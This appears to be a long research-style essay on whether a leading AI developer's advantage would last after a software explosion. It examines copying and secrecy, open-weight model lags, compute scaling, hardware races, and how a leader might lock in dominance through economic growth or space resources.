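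The fitted follower's own research is also very weak, only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the compute. A follower with stronger research would catch up sooner even if it started at the same speed, because its own research, unlike copying, wouldn't fade as the gap closed. In Gan's variants, it takes 9.1 months to catch up if copying supplies 61% of its initial progress, and 7.6 months if copying supplies 41%.

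A follower that copies nothing but has as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months. This is less than its six-month lag because compute has kept growing, so the follower has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. With a fixed stock of chips, it would need the full six months, as in the simple argument about pace and lag.

These results make it hard to say how much a leader gains from better secrecy. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time in Gan's main example from 12 to 14.9 months, but it would make no difference against the follower that copies nothing.

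A follower that depends on copying will also struggle to stay ahead. Gan simulates a 36-month pause in which the follower secretly keeps working throughout. It overtakes the paused leader but then has nobody to copy from, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. The leader resumes work at month 36 and, less than four months later, is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

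### A halted leader and a saturated one

Gan's leader chooses not to advance even though it could still make many improvements, while a leader at the software ceiling has none left to make. The follower gains on the leader in both cases, but a follower approaching a ceiling also faces diminishing returns on its own research.

Gan's model has no ceiling, so it leaves this out. To get a rough idea of the effect, suppose the follower in the table above is approaching a ceiling that the leader has already reached. The follower's own research adds 0.2 units a month at first, as before, but that rate then falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling.

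| Months after the leader stops | Gap to a halted leader | Gap to a saturated leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 0 (if it doesn't overtake) | 0.3 |

The difference is small for the first six months because most of the follower's progress comes from copying. After that, the saturated leader keeps a small advantage that halves about every four months but never quite disappears.

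However, the table overstates the gap the follower has to close. A saturated leader would have met the same diminishing returns and slowed down long before it stopped, so by then a follower six months behind would be much less than six units behind. A follower approaching a ceiling therefore probably progresses more slowly near the end but has a smaller gap to close.

Copying may also work better once the leader has stopped improving, because a stolen method can no longer go out of date while the follower is getting it working. In the extreme case, the follower steals the weights of the leader's best model and immediately matches that model's capability. Gan's equation can't represent such a theft because it assumes that a steady percentage leaks out each month.

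A halted leader has one option that a saturated leader lacks: it can start again when the follower gets close.

### How much do developers keep to themselves?

If developers already shared nearly all their methods, a follower would have few secrets to copy. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate what the whole field knows from what individual companies know. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of each score came from compute, the release date, the developer, and factors specific to that model.

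| Source of difference | Size, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| Progress shared across the field, from the first period studied to the last | 7.5 times |
| Most efficient major developer, compared with small developers | 61 times |
| Models from the same developer (90th percentile compared with 10th) | 41 times |
| Growth in training compute of the top-scoring model | About 5,000 times |

Microsoft has the 61-fold advantage. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers. So there seem to be large differences in know-how, but they show up mainly in smaller models. At the frontier, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance. This suggests that copying methods helps a follower more when it is trying to reach an old level of capability with little compute than when it is trying to match the newest model.

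The 61-fold figure may overstate how much is secret, because some of it could come from distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the output of a large one. Mertens and colleagues count a good "teacher" model as part of a developer's know-how, and they calculate compute from a model's own size and training data. A distilled model therefore looks very efficient, because the calculation leaves out the compute used for its teacher.

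The 41-fold spread within companies is another reason for caution. A developer that knows how to train one model very efficiently doesn't always train the next one that way, perhaps because the models have different purposes. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread within companies is 186-fold.

The study also can't show how fast secrets leak. It estimates one average advantage for each major developer over the whole period, so an advantage that lasted six months before everyone copied it would look like a smaller one that lasted throughout. To estimate δ, researchers would need to track particular techniques as they spread from one company to the next.

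Methods and data could also matter much more relative to compute during a software explosion. Compute explains most of the recent progress at the frontier because developers bought so much more of it. With a fixed stock of chips, further progress would have to come from methods and data, so a leader that kept both secret would be withholding everything that drove its progress.

### How far behind are followers now?

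Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are an imperfect but convenient stand-in for followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looked at how long they took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. It put the best open-weight model as of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier.

The lag is longer for some skills. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October matched the scores closed models had reached on cybersecurity six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

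Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But outside companies often run the open models for the private tests, and if they run them badly, the gap could look larger than it is.

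There's no clear sign that the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months on its capabilities index, and its estimate for 2026, published in May, was four months. The difference is too small to show a trend, and none of these figures measures how much of the followers' progress came from copying.

### Would copying speed up with research?

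If AI makes research ten times as fast but copying stays at its old pace, the leader can get much further ahead. The earlier follower was 0.8 OOM behind and copied 10% of the gap a month. If both developers' own research becomes ten times as fast at the same moment, the leader gains 1 OOM a month and the follower's own research adds 0.2 OOM. The leader reaches a ceiling of 11 OOMs after 11 months and stops. For simplicity, this example ignores the follower's diminishing returns near the ceiling.

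| What happens to copying | Gap when the leader stops | Time the follower then needs |
|---|---|---|
| It ends completely | 9.6 OOMs | 48 months |
| It stays at 10% of the gap a month | 5.6 OOMs | 13 months |
| It also becomes ten times as fast | 0.8 OOM | Less than 2 months |

Kokotajlo's views on this have changed over the years, and he has argued both sides. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he returns to his analogy of two cars on a motorway ramp and supposes that 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public discoveries. These discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars. The first car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

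How much followers gain from shared methods depends on developers continuing to publish. The secret sauce study by Mertens and colleagues suggests that shared methods may already account for less than 90% of progress, at least for small models. Large developers had learned to reach a fixed, fairly easy score with a fiftieth of the compute, and the study found that shared and proprietary methods had contributed about equally to that reduction.

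A follower might also use the leader's AI to build its own. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A rival with access to GPT-8 could use it to build the next model without paying to develop the earlier ones. But the leader doesn't have to release GPT-8. It could keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or limit how much outsiders can use it. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors can't train on it.

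However, according to Kokotajlo's review, a project that keeps its innovations secret loses the income from selling them, and less secretive rivals may then outcompete it. A leader can keep some of this income by selling the results without the method, as Google does when it lets people use its search engine but keeps the algorithm private. It would still give up whatever customers would have paid for its best model.

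Kokotajlo's main counterargument is that people leak and steal secrets at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. If AI research runs a hundred times as fast as before, spies won't automatically speed up too. He expects leaks and spying to decline, because once AI does all the research, no employee needs to know the important secrets and a rival has no human team to infiltrate. The leader's AI would also be better at defending the leader's computers than the follower's AI would be at breaking into them.

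One reply is that, even if all this is true, spies and hackers may not matter very much, because followers may learn more from what the leader openly sells and publishes. For example, when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, it showed everyone that the approach worked. Followers also have AI, and copying starts with clues that the original inventor lacked, so AI may speed up copying at least as much as invention.

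Kokotajlo answers that the follower's AI would be too far behind. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times its normal speed. If the follower then needs a month or two to work out how the leader did something, the leader has probably already replaced that method.

That answer is strongest while the leader is accelerating. Once the leader slows down, the follower's AI soon becomes good enough to copy quickly, and the things it copies stop going out of date. If copying in the example stayed at 10% a month until the leader stopped, then became ten times as fast, the follower would still fall 5.6 OOMs behind but would catch up in a little over three months instead of 13.

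Much also depends on how well the leader protects its models before automation begins. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign intelligence services, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after those companies build it. It argues that the companies might end up with a larger lead if they slowed down while improving their security. Slowing down would also leave Chinese developers with weaker models to distill.

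Companies have already begun to make copying harder. Tom's Hardware's November 2026 article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips at the same time, and several of them deny that distillation explains their progress. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a few weeks later, doesn't yet show a nine-month lag. If one does appear, it will be hard to tell how much of it is due to the lost access to chips.

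## Does equal software mean equal capability?

Two developers with equally good software can still have very different amounts of computing power. If one has ten times as many chips as the other, it also has ten times the effective compute, and the other can't close that gap by copying its methods.

Differences of this size already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower can try to make up for having less compute with better software, but no better software exists at the software ceiling.

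The richer developer can use its extra chips to train a better model, run more copies of it, or both. By the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the training compute should train a model about three times as large, which takes about three times as much compute to run. So with ten times the chips, it could train this larger model and still run about three times as many copies as its rival. More copies are plainly useful to anyone with many separate tasks, but it is less clear how much better the larger model would be.

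### Why large budgets might stop mattering

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that even a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage. Their "meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget.

They start from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model improves with training compute:

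L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute in FLOP. L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.7 is the loss no model can avoid, because text is never completely predictable. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The table shows their formulas' results. The last column is the average number of tokens an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts text better.

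| Years | Richer developer's compute advantage | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (the peak) | 13 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 220 |

After ten years, the richer developer has 340,000 times as much compute as the poorer one, but its advantage in loss is less than half its peak. The richer developer has almost no avoidable loss left, while the poorer one is still improving.

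With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years instead of three.

A software ceiling would weaken this argument, because most of the poorer developer's progress comes from better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving at the start and everything else in the example stayed the same, the gap would peak after about eight years and be more than twice as large. And if neither developer got more or better chips, the gap would stop changing. With chips that improve 1.4-fold a year, a developer on a fixed budget would need nearly seven years to increase its compute tenfold.

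However, the gap might be tiny by then. At 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, a tenfold advantage lowers the loss by 0.06. If a developer started with 10²⁸ FLOP and its software improved by 11 OOMs, the same advantage would lower the loss by only 0.0004. The formula isn't reliable that far beyond the models it describes, but it suggests that the leftover OOM would matter less with a higher software ceiling, at least for predicting text.

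### From predicting text to doing useful work

Few people care about loss for its own sake, so Gundlach and colleagues also look at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. Rich and poor developers' models get similar scores at first, then very different ones, and finally similar ones again.

The richer developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. Gundlach and colleagues raise a model's score to the power of the number of steps, so a model that is right 80% of the time completes a five-step task only 33% of the time. No model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off at that level, which limits the gap on long tasks.

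They also found that, on MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best models overall and the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had narrowed considerably by 2025. But this is better evidence about what customers can buy cheaply than about whether other developers are catching up, because a leading company may have made the best cheap model itself, perhaps by distilling its own expensive one.

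The evidence on training is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues had no data on the models' training compute, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap looked either constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The largest gap in the price comparison came in 2023 and 2024, while their model of training predicted that the gap would peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters.

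The argument also applies only to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. There is only so much to learn from that text, so everyone approaches the same limit. AI that learns by trial and error, or from data that other AI has generated, can acquire skills that aren't in the text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to it. Even for ordinary text, a small difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, a model needs to have learned arithmetic to predict some tokens, but those tokens are so rare that they have little effect on its average loss.

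### Advantages that don't disappear

The same research group has since narrowed its claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether rich and poor developers converge depends on how one measures capability.

They prove that if a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on an exam, the leader's and follower's scores must converge as long as the effective compute of both keeps growing exponentially. If it has no maximum, the scores converge only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute. Suppose the leader gains one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute a year and the follower gains half an OOM. After 10 years they have gained 10 and 5 OOMs, and after 20 years, 20 and 10. The difference has doubled, but the leader's gain is still twice the follower's. So the gap grows on a measure that rises by a fixed amount with each OOM, and stays constant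 on one that rises by a fixed amount each time the number of OOMs doubles. For the gap to disappear, the measure has to rise even more slowly.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. They assume that a leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-4, and that a developer with a constant budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The table uses their formulas.

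| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Other developer's time horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Other developer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 7 | 400 hours | 9.5 hours | 99% | 87% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | Almost 100% | 99% |

These are stylised estimates, not forecasts. But a user who checks an AI's work every hour would eventually notice little difference between the two models, while anyone handing over a project lasting several years would need the leader's.

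Some evidence suggests that time horizons keep growing with compute when the software stays the same. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the training algorithms were nearly the same. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of data. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because it covers only two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

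### How much is one OOM worth?

We can use these studies to estimate roughly how much a tenfold advantage in compute improves performance. Mertens and colleagues found that it raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Whitfill and colleagues report that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, and estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Combined with a seven-month doubling time for the time horizon, these findings imply that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about three times as long.

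| Measure | Developer with fewer chips | Developer with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable loss | 100 | 70 |
| MMLU-Pro, middle of the range | 50% | 69% |
| MMLU-Pro, near the top | 90% | 95% |
| Time horizon | 16 hours | About 50 hours |
| Copies of the same model | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues used a figure of 4.5 points per doubling on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is also worth about 15 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. On current evidence, a tenfold advantage is substantial, though far smaller than the gaps of several orders of magnitude that could open up during a software explosion.

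On an exam, the advantage shrinks as scores approach the maximum. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that among the largest models, each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro. But a model that goes from 98% to 99% makes half as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from the Chinchilla scaling law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, while the result from Mertens and colleagues implies that 10 times is enough. These estimates are too far apart to say precisely how much more reliable the richer developer's AI would be.

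Ten times the chips could also provide more than one OOM of effective compute. Some algorithms, such as the Transformer, work better in larger training runs, so the same software could bring a larger efficiency gain to the developer with more chips.

### Small margins in direct competition

In 2023, Pilz and colleagues described both possibilities: the biggest spenders discover new capabilities first, but they lose their advantage on tasks where performance nears a ceiling. For example, an app that recognises a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words.

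They make an exception for zero-sum competition, where success depends on being better than an opponent. In financial trading, a slightly faster trader can take a profit before anyone else does. Lawyers try to defeat each other's arguments, and entertainers compete for the same audience. A small advantage may be worth a lot in these fields, even if both models are close to the ceiling.

A chess program on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer isn't needed to beat people, though it may still help against other programs. Similarly, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips might automate nearly all office work as well as the leader does, yet lose whenever their AI systems compete directly.

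But even in zero-sum contests, extra compute may bring few additional wins when both sides play almost perfectly, particularly in games that can end in a draw. Luck also matters. If a customer awards a contract to whichever model scores highest in a noisy test, two nearly equal models will each win about half the time.

In cybersecurity, the leader might benefit more from extra copies of its model than from a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer near the performance ceiling could use its larger stock of chips to run more or faster copies that look for attacks. The extra copies don't help much where attack is easier than defence. Even an excellent model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. And if AI above a certain level makes a weapon possible, another developer's better AI matters little unless it can stop the attack.

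A smaller developer can also concentrate its chips on one field. Pilz and colleagues mention small models that outperformed GPT-4 at specialised work, such as finance. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* distinguishes "crowding", in which developers reach similar overall performance, from "monoculture", in which they also share strengths and weaknesses. A follower that trails by an order of magnitude overall could therefore match the leader in the field it cares about most.

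### What has happened so far?

Recent evidence mostly supports Pilz and colleagues' account of how new capabilities arise and spread. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Several other developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute.

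Compute has also become more important at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that it accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first part of their data and 88% in the last. Neil Thompson co-wrote both this study and *Meek Models*, and the two don't contradict each other. The study covers a period when training compute grew rapidly and scores were well below 100%, while *Meek Models* is about what happens once more compute brings smaller gains.

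In some uses, smaller models already seem to do almost as well as larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet in head-to-head comparisons people preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But easy tests can hide a large difference. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into one with 7 billion. The small model scored 93% to R1's 97% on one set of maths problems, but 56% to R1's 80% on the harder AIME competition.

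Distillation could make the remaining compute gap smaller than it looks, because a follower that trains on the leader's outputs benefits from the leader's chips. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less.

### The race can move to hardware

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much developers at the software ceiling could still increase their effective compute with better chips or with more chips. The calculations come from a note that Forethought calls rough.

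| Source of growth | Room left | Basis of the estimate | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | About 6 OOMs | From 10¹³ FLOP per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹, close to Landauer's limit | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips |
| More chips, powered on Earth | About 5 OOMs | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power increases the energy supply 3,000-fold | Years to build factories |
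| More chips, powered from space | About 9 OOMs more | Solar collectors in space capture the sun's whole output | Not estimated |

Better chips and more chips on Earth add up to 11 OOMs, the same as the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for software. But the present kind of chip can provide only about 2 of the 6 OOMs from better chips. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that such chips could become 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient. The other 4 or so OOMs would need a new kind of chip. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond the 6 OOMs.

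The estimate for chip production assumes that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025 and could eventually use 10% to 30%. Each new data centre uses up part of this 100-fold increase.

Hardware progress could also speed itself up. *Three Types* puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 65% if AI automates only chip research, and about 80% if AI and robots automate only chip production. So far, each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots, if materials didn't run out.

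At first, though, this race would be much slower than a software explosion. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, self-replicating robots might double in number in about a year. If chip production grew at that rate, 5 OOMs would take about 17 years. A six-month lag would mean a 1.4-fold gap, compared with about 340-fold in the earlier software example (median values, 11 OOMs of headroom). Production might eventually grow much faster. *Three Types* notes that fruit flies, with their tiny brains, can double in number within days, though machines may not be able to make chips that quickly.

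### Who would hold the chips?

Software and chip designs can be copied without taking anything from the original owner, but a factory or a power station can't. So even if every developer reached the best possible software and chip design, they wouldn't necessarily end up with equal capability, because those with more energy and factories would have more compute.

*Three Types* therefore expects power to become less concentrated as AI progress depends on more of the economy. In a software explosion, whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms is in control. Most AI chips are in the United States, so one country or even one company could pull far ahead. If progress also needs better chips, the leader depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands that make chips and chipmaking machines. If it needs many more factories, mines and power stations, countries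 that can quickly build these become important. *Three Types* names China and the Gulf states, and suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can permit construction more easily.

This would spread power among more countries, but not necessarily evenly. The country with the most factories could still dominate, and a company with much better AI might learn to make chips without its former suppliers.

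Epoch AI thinks the United States' lead over China in compute is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because the United States is building data centres on a huge scale while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold back Chinese developers. It is much less certain about the longer term. Fogelson and colleagues add that export controls can create a lasting gap only in capabilities that keep improving with more compute. Where performance has a maximum, the controls only delay the follower.

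The leader must also be able to pay for its chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If customers won't pay much more for slightly better AI, companies may buy fewer chips, and followers could narrow the gap in compute too.

The hardware race may also follow the software race without a pause. *Three Types* describes a scenario in which a software explosion of 6 OOMs or more greatly shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so hardware progress takes over before anyone notices a slowdown. The leader would then start the hardware race while its software was still far better than anyone else's.

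If followers use a pause to catch up on software, the contest becomes slower and favours whoever has the most factories and energy. A follower that builds chips faster can then overtake the leader, not just draw level. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips and doubles its stock every 12 months, while a more industrial rival doubles its own every nine. The rival would draw level in about ten years and then move ahead.

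## How could a leader make a temporary lead permanent?

A temporary lead can have permanent effects if the leader uses it to do something rivals can't undo after they catch up, such as disarming them. So it matters whether the lead lasts longer than such a step would take.

Let W(G) be the lead window for a gap of size G, meaning the time during which the leader is at least that far ahead. If a step needs a gap of G and takes time D, the leader can finish it only if

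D < W(G)

The result must also last after the followers have equally good software. In the earlier example with median values, 11 OOMs of headroom and a six-month head start, the leader was at least a hundredfold ahead for about seven months. If it needed an advantage that large, it could finish a five-month step but not a two-year one. It would also need some of those months to recognise its advantage and decide how to use it.

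A leader might try to outgrow everyone else, claim resources that nobody owns yet, use force, or hold its rivals back. Some of these take much longer than others.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant peacefully, just by growing faster than everyone else. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene with force.

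In recent history, economies have doubled roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. AI that could do all mental and physical work might change this, because a country could then use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output. A bigger economy could build more of these workers and would grow faster. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

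He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The growth rate on this curve is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

The table applies the equation to a leader with 60% of world output. The other countries trade with one another and grow as a single economy. At the chosen value of k, the leader initially grows by 3% a year and the others by 2%.

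| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes in the last few years. In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite a few months after year 33, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

As in a software race, a fixed lag becomes a larger gap when growth speeds up. Davidson gives the example of an economy 50% larger than its rival, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both economies later double every two years and the lag stays at 14 years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. He thinks economies might eventually double in weeks.

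Davidson accepts that a lead gained by outgrowing the world would also end, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries would then catch up. So outgrowing the world isn't irreversible by itself, but it could give the leader a much larger advantage and more time to use it.

### Why half the world matters

One objection is that countries that trade grow together, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading and the other countries formed a bloc, the bloc would be three times as large as the American economy and would grow three times as fast at first. With the same k as in the table, the American share would fall to about 1% after 26 years.

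Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade and still outgrow the others, which would put it in a strong negotiating position.

He thinks the leading AI country could plausibly reach that size. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying it by eight would give the United States 72% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with less than a tenth of world output.

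The United States and its allies might also form a bloc. By Forethought's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have 50.5% of world output, and they would lose that majority if Australia left. At 3% growth, the bloc would be only about eight months ahead of the rest of the world. For that lead to grow into 99% of world output, both economies would have to double about every five weeks. If the leader started with 60%, both would have to double only about every two years.

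Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out how to build the chipmaking machines it now gets from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. Once economies were doubling every year or every few weeks, the leader would soon make up the loss. He thinks the leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a deal that still let it pull ahead.

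This reply depends on everyone losing about the same fraction of their production. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the others lost one third. Its share would drop to 43%, and the others would then outgrow it. A country that imports its chipmaking machines could well lose more than the countries that make them.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology developed elsewhere, and followers could do the same with a leader's robots and factories. The leader could ban exports, but its companies would lose sales and the country would be poorer for a while. Many Americans would also object to cutting off other democracies for the sake of dominance.

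He sees two main ways a country might make the effort anyway. A small group that had seized power might want to dominate the world, and could use obedient AI to control what companies sold. Or the United States and its allies might extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He remains unsure whether copying would stop an American-led bloc from producing over 90% of world output.

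Members of such a bloc might also worry about setting a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that some might take the risk, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help them make promises they couldn't break. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. But the reply about governments works only for a single country, and Davidson thinks a coalition of allies is the most likely to try.

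### Claiming resources in space

A leader that owned most of the resources could keep its economic advantage even after others had caught up on technology. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so far more resources could be claimed in space than on Earth.

Suppose a country has a quarter of the Earth's resources but produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. When the others catch up, its share falls to about a quarter. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy in the meantime, it keeps about 90% of output permanently. Forethought argues that a leader could lock in its position this way even if each country claimed space resources only in proportion to the size of its economy.

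Claiming space resources in proportion to output wouldn't make a country dominant if it wasn't already. A country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the resources, one and a half times as much as everyone else combined. Space would turn a modest lead into a dominant one only if the race were winner-takes-all, with the 60% country getting over 90% of the energy. Davidson thinks this is plausible because the first to arrive might have an advantage, but he doesn't try to settle the question. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their independence.

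He doesn't estimate how long any of this would take. Increasing energy use a billionfold takes about 30 doublings. If machines in space doubled once a year, this would take 30 years, and followers a few months behind would have equally good software for most of that time. If the machines doubled every two weeks, the same growth would take a little over a year.

The leader might not need to build everything before the others arrived if it could keep them out. But a follower with equally good software could ignore a claim that the leader couldn't defend, so this route may ultimately depend on force.

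### Would the leader's factories come in time?

Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo have debated whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to outgrow the world. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country could do it if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson thinks the United States might manage it, but is much less confident.

They agree that the leader needs more than half of the world's physical capital by the time its rivals have similar AI, which will be soon after its software explosion ends. Physical capital includes factories, robots and power stations, and is counted here by how useful it is for further growth. Davidson explains that half matters because people learn to make better machines partly by making a lot of them. If the rest of the world has equally good AI and more factories, it will build more machines in the next doubling, learn more from them, and then grow faster.

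Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap. The leader's AI would be designing robots and converting factories while it was still improving itself. In his example, Israel is six months ahead. It sells software, drugs and films worldwide and spends the income on minerals and other materials. When the United States starts converting factories to make its first robots, Israel's advanced factories are already making large numbers of advanced robots. He first imagined the United States with over ten times as much compute as Israel, then noticed that the United States would catch up too quickly, so he simply assumed that it would need six more months.

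Davidson expects industrial growth to continue for years after software progress slows, which would give the others time to catch up. The table shows how quickly a leader's physical capital would have to double to overtake everyone else's before the lead ended. The company rows use Forethought's figure of $400 trillion for the rest of the world's capital, and the whole table assumes the others' capital doesn't grow.

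| Leader | Doublings needed | Six-month lead | Nine-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $250 billion of capital | 10.6 | 17 days | 26 days | 10 weeks |
| Company with $1 trillion | 8.6 | 3 weeks | 1 month | 12 weeks |
| Country with a quarter of the world's capital | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Current evidence suggests slower growth than this. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American data on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. He finds that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years including construction delays.

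The start would be even slower, because the world has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four.

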